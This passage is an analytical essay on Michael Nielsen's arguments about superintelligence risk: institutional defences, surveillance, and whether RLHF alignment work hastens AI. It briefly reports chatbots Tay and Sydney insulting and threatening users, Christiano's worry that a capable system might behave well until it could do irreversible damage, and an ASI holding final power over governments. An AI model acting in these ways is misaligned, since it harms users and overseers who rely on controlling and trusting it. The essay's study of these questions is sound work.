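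A different proposal, from a reader who discussed the April 2025 essay, would make dominance less necessary by aligning AI to a principle such as never developing technologies that human institutions can't keep up with. People have often foreseen such dangers early, as with mirror bacteria, and physicists conceived of a nuclear chain reaction before anyone discovered fission. An ASI ought to be even better at foreseeing these dangers.

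This has one advantage over ordinary guardrails, which keep a known recipe from users. An ASI that declined to search for the recipe would have nothing to leak. But Nielsen's general argument in that essay still applies, because a system that looks for useful truths will also come across dangerous ones close to them. Other developers would have to adopt the principle too, and an ASI that turned down profitable research would be at a disadvantage against one that didn't.

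The two proposals are strongest when combined in a singleton that follows the principle itself and imposes it on everyone else. Another participant in the discussion objected to Leong that an ASI aligned in this strong sense would have to dissolve existing institutions, which would resist. An ASI that served one state or corporation instead might itself be a catastrophe. Leong replied that the ASI's makers could instruct it to preserve existing institutions, and either to give only advice or to intervene only against near-extinction disasters.

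An ASI that only gives advice can't stop a government that ignores it, and one that intervenes would need the power to shut down a secret laboratory run by the American or Chinese state. Parliaments and courts might survive, but they would no longer have the final say over the use of force. Someone who fears recipes for ruin enough could accept that loss. But giving an ASI this power is a much larger goal than making a chatbot behave well, and few people working on alignment today would say they are working towards it.

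Another commenter, Sharmake, agreed with much of Nielsen's April 2025 essay but thought distance could limit the danger. If people do build aligned ASI, he expects that within 100 years they will probably also build Dyson swarms, vast numbers of structures orbiting the Sun. Communities so far apart could cut themselves off before a disaster spread. This protection could come too late if someone discovers a recipe for ruin in the first decade.

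### Can institutions keep up?

The sceptical reply that Nielsen rates highest is that institutions adapt as threats appear, which doesn't rely on alignment. Even if guardrails fail, governments can control dangerous equipment, police forces and intelligence agencies can look for people planning attacks, and ASI can help them. In the April 2025 essay, he expects this approach to work well in the short term.

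How much the institutions would have to stop depends on how many people would want to use a recipe. Few people want to end the world, but Nielsen points to Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some of them trained scientists. Its leaders moved from predicting the apocalypse to trying to cause it. Their attacks killed dozens of people and injured thousands, far fewer than they had hoped. Nielsen worries that ASI would make such groups more competent. He also thinks that the wish for power is a more common motive than the wish for apocalypse. In a footnote to *Which Future?*, he gives the example of nuclear deterrence, in which governments that don't want to destroy the world work hard to be able to. Police can't raid these governments as they could a cult's compound.

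Part of Nielsen's answer to the institutional reply is that protecting against a new threat often requires a whole society to coordinate. Protection therefore moves "at the speed of institutional change, not technological change", as he writes in *Which Future?*. An ASI could design a vaccine or draft a law in an afternoon, but people would still have to run the factories that make the vaccine and vote on the law.

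In the April 2025 essay, Nielsen also writes that simple weapons can be very hard to defend against, and that a cheap attack may have no cheap defence. He adds in the postscript that failing in one area could be disastrous, even if defences improve in all the others. But attack won't necessarily be cheaper than defence, and sometimes the defence comes first, as it did with the cryptographic flaws of 2026.

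In the postscript, Nielsen offers some support for the sceptics. People in 5000 BCE, he argues, would have expected ruin if told that individuals would one day have a thousand times as much destructive power. Instead, people developed the rule of law, democracy and the separation of powers. He also mentions the US Department of Defense, which has never staged a coup despite its astounding power. These are good reasons to believe that institutions can govern something stronger than themselves. But those institutions took a very long time to develop, and ASI would speed up change.

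### Fire codes and safe matches

In *Which Future?*, Nielsen uses fire safety to explain his alternative to aligning each AI system. We deal with fire by changing the materials in buildings, installing alarms, training firefighters and enforcing codes, not by "putting guardrails on matches". He calls this approach external alignment. The principle behind it, which he gives in a footnote to the June 2025 postscript, is that safety is a property of a system in a particular environment, never of the system alone.

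Fire safety is expensive. In the postscript, Nielsen cites an estimate that the United States spent $273 billion on fire protection in 2014 and lost $55 billion to fire, together about 1.9 per cent of GDP. That is about $5 of protection for every dollar of loss. (The "more than $300 billion" a year for fire safety in *Which Future?* is probably the sum of the two.) Most of the protection is built into buildings, where nobody notices it, and people developed it over thousands of years.

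The comparison is slightly flawed, because safety matches exist and they helped. Making the product safer and making the surroundings safer usually go together, and Nielsen agrees in the postscript that a safe world with ASI would need aligned ASIs. A more serious problem is that people had many chances to learn from fires. After cities burned, survivors rebuilt in brick and building codes became stricter. A recipe for ruin might allow no second attempt, so people would have to build defences before the first disaster, without knowing what it would destroy.

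The ideas for doing this are still speculative. *Which Future?* mentions two for protection against disease. The biotechnology executive Hannu Rajaniemi has suggested wearable devices that would detect threats in the environment and adjust the wearer's immune system in real time. The other idea is to secure buildings, which Nielsen argues rich societies could afford if biological disasters became common enough. It draws on the researcher Carl Shulman's observation that high-containment laboratory space costs only a small multiple of San Francisco property, with both very roughly $1,000 a square foot.

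### Watching everyone

If no material or building could stop a recipe for ruin, somebody would have to stop the people who tried to use it. Nick Bostrom reached this conclusion in his 2019 paper, arguing that the world would need policing good enough to catch almost anyone who began preparing an act of mass destruction, and global governance strong enough to bind states even where their security was at stake. His example of such policing was a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" and "freedom officers" monitor them. Nielsen noted in December 2023 that Bostrom says several times that this is an extreme remedy, worth considering mainly if a catastrophic technology is both likely and close.

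In the December notes, Nielsen proposes aiming for "provably beneficial surveillance" instead of provably safe AI, because provably safe AI works only if good people build all the ASIs. The surveillance system would have to detect and suppress catastrophic threats while guaranteeing freedoms at least as good as those we have now. By "provably" he means the strongest safeguards available, with mathematical proof where possible. He finds the name Orwellian and suspects there are other solutions, but he thinks people should get past their first reaction and ask whether anyone could design surveillance that protects liberty.

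Nielsen has two reasons for hope about surveillance. First, Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about a typical citizen, yet Apple and other big data collectors have done much less harm than he would have predicted in 2000. Second, most surveillance systems have developed with little outside oversight and no competition, so nobody has tried some obvious improvements. *Which Future?* gives some technical examples. Homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on data without decrypting it, could let a company screen orders for synthetic DNA without reading its customers' designs. Related methods could let inspectors check a nuclear warhead without learning how it works.

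These methods limit what a watcher learns, but they don't determine who may watch or what happens when a new government changes the list of forbidden things. Nielsen warns in *Which Future?* that people who run surveillance gain power over everyone else, and that a system relying on trusted authorities is a recipe for authoritarianism. He asks whether surveillance can protect people without that risk and answers, "Not with current understanding." Meanwhile, he sees countries sliding into surveillance after each crisis, often under systems designed by the police.

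Nielsen's objections to guardrails also apply to his own proposal. What counts as "beneficial" depends on shifting agreement as much as what counts as "safe" does, and the system would have to work in every country, including those whose rulers would like its powers without its guarantees. Bostrom says that stopping an attack would depend on how long it takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are and whether they look different from innocent behaviour. The teenager in Nielsen's oracle question needs only a month and arouses no suspicion. To catch him, the authorities would have to infer his intentions from ordinary purchases and reading, and a government could use the same ability to find its critics.

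## Does alignment work make the danger worse?

In 2016, Microsoft released a chatbot named Tay on Twitter. It learned from the people who talked to it, and was soon using racial slurs and denying the Holocaust. In the September 2023 essay, Nielsen compares Tay with ChatGPT, which people can also get to do terrible things, but only with more effort. He thinks that if ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, AI would still be a minor story on an inside page of the *New York Times*.

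Nielsen concludes that practical alignment work speeds up AI development. Good behaviour makes a model attractive to customers, and other firms can build products on it. Investors expect a profit, and governments find less to object to. The money from customers and investors then pays for more capable models. Nielsen compares alignment techniques to the systems that control when a nuclear bomb goes off. Without those systems, bombs would go off at random, so nobody would build them and there would be no nuclear threat.

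The comparison treats two kinds of engineering as one. A reliable trigger makes a bomb worth building, while a lock against accidents makes an existing bomb safer, and hardly anyone blames the engineers who add locks. RLHF had some of both effects. How much it resembles the trigger depends on whether companies could have sold chatbots without it.

### What RLHF added

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI measured the effect on usefulness in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), published some months before ChatGPT. They started with GPT-3, which continued whatever text people gave it. They first trained it to imitate good answers written by contractors, then applied RLHF, using the contractors' rankings of its answers. They called the result InstructGPT.

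Raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a GPT-3 of the same size about 85 per cent of the time, and about 71 per cent of the time when GPT-3 was given some worked examples to follow. They also preferred the answers of a version of InstructGPT less than a hundredth the size of GPT-3 to GPT-3's own. The RLHF stage took little computing, about 60 petaflop/s-days against 3,640 for GPT-3's original training.

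60 ÷ 3,640 ≈ 1.6 per cent

This is good evidence that alignment work can make a model more useful. It is weaker evidence about commercial value, since the raters weren't paying for the answers. ChatGPT's success added some evidence of commercial value. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after its launch. But ChatGPT also had a stronger underlying model than the original GPT-3 and a simple chat window that anyone could use, so its popularity doesn't show how much RLHF contributed.

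### A few days or a few months?

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of RLHF who worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, defended that work in a 2023 essay on its impact. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen says Tay's failure helped give OpenAI and Anthropic the incentive to develop such techniques, but that can be only part of the history, because Christiano first wrote about the approach in 2015, the year before Tay.

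Christiano wanted to get a basic method working so that researchers could study where it fails. He expected it to fail because people can't easily judge the consequences of a very capable system's actions, and such a system might behave well until it could do irreversible damage. Most researchers he talked to before 2017 thought training on human ratings was too expensive to be practical, so they weren't interested in its deeper problems. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other before a human judge, also need many of the same techniques. In the discussion below his essay, he concedes that this follow-up work needed models roughly a hundred times larger than he had expected. He calls this the most compelling argument that the early work achieved little, since researchers could have waited.

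He guesses "wildly" that his work on RLHF and early language models accelerated AI progress by a few tenths of a per cent during those years. He estimates the total acceleration at a few days, which roughly matches 0.3 per cent of four years.

0.003 × 1,461 days ≈ 4 days

Christiano thinks the number is small because companies had alternatives. He thinks training a model to imitate good conversations works nearly as well, and that somebody would have adopted RLHF once it mattered commercially. He also expects part of any delay to be lost later, because people would underestimate AI for longer and then spend faster once they noticed their mistake. He compares keeping AI unhelpful in order to slow it down with lobbying against improvements to the tax code so that taxes will hurt more and the public will oppose them.

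One commenter thought this far too low. He estimated that ChatGPT had led to roughly $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and attributed most of that to RLHF. Christiano at first found the figure unreasonable, but accepted it once the commenter explained that he was counting total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 per cent. They still disagreed about how much the release of ChatGPT had sped up AI. Christiano estimated one to four weeks in total, and the commenter eight to sixteen.

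Microsoft then came close to testing this in February 2023, when it released a chatbot, known as Sydney, in its Bing search engine. Sydney insulted and threatened some users, and outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it by imitation, without RLHF. The commenter took its behaviour as evidence that imitation couldn't replace RLHF in a commercial product. Others replied that Microsoft had just done the training badly, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF didn't. InstructGPT's raters preferred RLHF to imitation alone, which gives the commenter some support. But neither case shows how long a determined company would have needed to find an alternative to RLHF.

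In 2023, Nielsen admired the integrity of Christiano's essay but thought Christiano was "only partially facing up to" how much his work would hasten ASI. In the June 2025 postscript, Nielsen adds that this will keep happening, because each more capable generation of models will need better alignment techniques to remain acceptable, and companies will get them. This is a fair reason to consider the effects of more than one researcher or product, but not a reason to reject Christiano's estimate for his own work. Nielsen doesn't offer an alternative estimate.

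### Does the harm exceed the benefit?

It is hard to deny that alignment work speeds up AI at least a little, and Christiano doesn't deny it. We can only guess whether the speedup is large enough to matter. After allowing for what others would have done anyway, the guesses range from days to months. There is almost no direct evidence that the harm exceeds the benefit, because that depends on what people would have done with the extra time.

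An invented figure makes the trade-off clearer. Suppose that each extra year before ASI would lower the chance of catastrophe by 2 percentage points, because governments and others would use it to prepare. The cost of losing four days would then be:

2 × 4 ÷ 365 ≈ 0.02 percentage points

Losing sixteen weeks would add about 0.6 points to the risk. Someone who thinks loss of control is the main danger can easily believe that RLHF research has lowered the risk by more than that. Someone who expects ASI to make recipes for ruin available however well its makers align it will think the research has helped too little to justify losing even a few days. If nobody would use the extra year to prepare, losing part of it does no harm. The amount of time lost therefore matters less than which danger is greater and how well people would prepare for it.

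In September 2023, Nielsen left the question open. His alignment dilemma was that avoiding alignment work might lose humanity its only chance of building safe systems, while doing it might bring disaster sooner and improve the odds only slightly. He disliked the dilemma partly because it divides people who should be allies. It also discourages careful people from practical work, where they would learn fastest because they could test their ideas on real systems and find out which are wrong.

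By June 2025, Nielsen had mostly made up his mind. He wrote that he believed many people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic had made human extinction "or some similarly bad outcome more likely". He called this a very strong statement and said he had never so desperately hoped to be totally wrong. He advised people choosing a job that one more person should almost never work on market-supplied safety, because the world always has plenty of people willing to do what the owners of capital want.

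In *Which Future?*, Nielsen argues that companies supply safety well when a lack of it harms their own customers and the harm is obvious at once. Airline deaths per passenger have fallen roughly fiftyfold in fifty years, and he counts the billions Boeing lost over its 737 MAX as a sign that this market works. The market for safety works badly when the harm takes decades to appear, as with asbestos, or falls on other people, as with air pollution. He expects much of the harm from ASI to be like this, hidden in the models for a long time and not traceable to any one company. AI companies already take credit for advances in drug design, but he doubts they will accept blame if others use the same know-how to make something deadly.

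He also describes a feedback loop. Alignment researchers make the systems easier to adopt, so the companies grow and train more alignment researchers, who often believe that loss of control is the core threat. In the 2025 postscript he goes further, saying that the companies "manufacture that belief" out of partial truths. He had heard people at the major companies say that only insiders can contribute meaningfully to safety. He disagrees, because part of the danger comes from the laws of physics, which no lab can make safer.

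The economic argument is better evidence that another alignment researcher does little good than that he does harm. If a company would fill the post anyway, a candidate who turns it down doesn't slow AI either. Existing staff can have made extinction more likely only if they were hard to replace, which is more plausible for the people who invented the methods than for the hundredth person to apply them. Christiano has the reverse problem, because if others would have developed RLHF anyway, it is harder to argue that developing it did much good. The commenter recalled that defenders of RLHF used to say their work mattered because others might not do it. Christiano answered that doing the work before it had commercial value gave safety researchers a head start, though it presumably gave product teams one too.

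The market may also supply less safety than Nielsen thinks. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, argues that competition pushes every leading company to underinvest in safety because falling behind is too damaging. He was about to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates the safety of AI companies' systems. Both men could be right if companies spend freely on making products polite but too little on keeping much more capable systems under control. Some alignment research would then be neglected, which is consistent with Nielsen's claim that alignment is "mostly" market-supplied, and his rule of avoiding what the market wants would allow people to do it.

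### The doomed rock climber

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne reach a similar conclusion without relying on markets. In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, they imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would only postpone the fall until she is high enough for it to kill her, so it would be wrong to give it to her.

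Their argument, applied to AI, has four premises. First, a serious failure, which they define as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, is certain to happen at some point. Second, the more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse things will be. Third, safety measures raise the level of power at which we should expect that first failure. Fourth, we shouldn't do what we expect to make things worse. They present the conclusion as a puzzle and ask anyone who finds it repugnant to say which premise is false.

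Nielsen argues that safety work does harm by attracting customers and money, while Cappelen and colleagues argue that it does harm by working for a while. They touch on Nielsen's point only briefly, when they note that seemingly safe AI will attract funding and so bring disaster sooner.

The obvious premise to reject is that failure is certain. They reply that safety measures always depend on fallible people, and that near-perfect safety is much harder to achieve than damage. That makes failure likely over a long enough period, but not certain. A less obvious problem is that the argument counts only the first failure. An early, minor failure helps if developers then stop or learn something from it, but otherwise they just try again. When Microsoft's chatbot Tay failed, nobody died, and the industry went back to building AI with better safety measures.

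### Safety from outside the companies

In the June 2025 postscript, Nielsen answers the question of what to do instead with "I wish I knew." He suggests judging a person's work by whether it makes AI companies more central and powerful or builds capacity elsewhere in society. He favours work on governance, a pause or slowdown, new institutions, and defences developed outside the companies.

He names three programmes of this kind. Differential technological development, a term Bostrom introduced in 2002, means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers. The cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin proposed d/acc, short for defensive (or decentralised) acceleration, which favours technologies that help people protect themselves without giving more power to a central authority. "Coceleration" is Nielsen's own word for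 advancing safety along with capabilities. Its ideas include taxes on dangerous AI and the surveillance with guarantees for liberty that he proposed earlier. He admits that these ideas look like ways of centralising power, and says they would have to decentralise it to work.

One reader of the April 2025 essay justifiably complained that it was hard to tell what Nielsen was advocating, because the essay names these programmes without defining them. Nielsen agrees that he doesn't see a complete path to success, though he thinks succeeding isn't obviously harder than "making sand superintelligent". He also admits that people who build defences will rely more and more on AI, so their work will strengthen the AI companies too. He struggles with this in his own work and asks readers for ideas.

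Chris Leong objected that such defences only gain time. But the harm RLHF is supposed to have done is also a matter of time, in that it brought ASI a few months closer. Anyone who blames alignment researchers for that should value defences that win the months back. Leong's objection is serious only if an aligned ASI would provide a permanent solution, as Leong hopes.

The reader who found the proposals vague had a stronger reply. He argued that American and Chinese companies are already racing towards superintelligence, that no serious political force opposes them, and that alignment research is the only organised effort to make the outcome good for people. With AI's help, he added, researchers might get through years of alignment theory in months. If the race would continue at nearly the same speed without alignment work, that work adds little danger and may be the only protection available.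 Calling it the only organised effort was an exaggeration, given groups like METR, but he was right that giving up alignment work doesn't by itself produce a treaty.

### Leaving the companies

In October 2026, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio (2026) gave advice close to Nielsen's in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, which addressed the researchers he had trained and those who had trained on his work. He admitted to years of motivated reasoning, telling himself that catastrophic risks were remote and that others would find the fixes in time. His admission is good testimony about how people come to believe what suits their work, but it concerns his own deep learning research, so it doesn't show that safety research speeds up AI.

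Nielsen's model for leaving an AI company is the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who quit the Manhattan Project once it was clear the Nazis were no longer pursuing a bomb. Nielsen says in *Which Future?* that Rotblat knew quitting wouldn't affect whether the Allies built one. His leaving did good later, when he helped found and then led the Pugwash conferences, which helped bring about the nuclear treaties. By this example, leaving is useful mainly for what the person does next.

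Benton's move from Anthropic's safety team to METR fits this pattern, but his complaint is different from Nielsen's. Benton says companies underinvest in safety, and a company that acted on that would hire more safety researchers.
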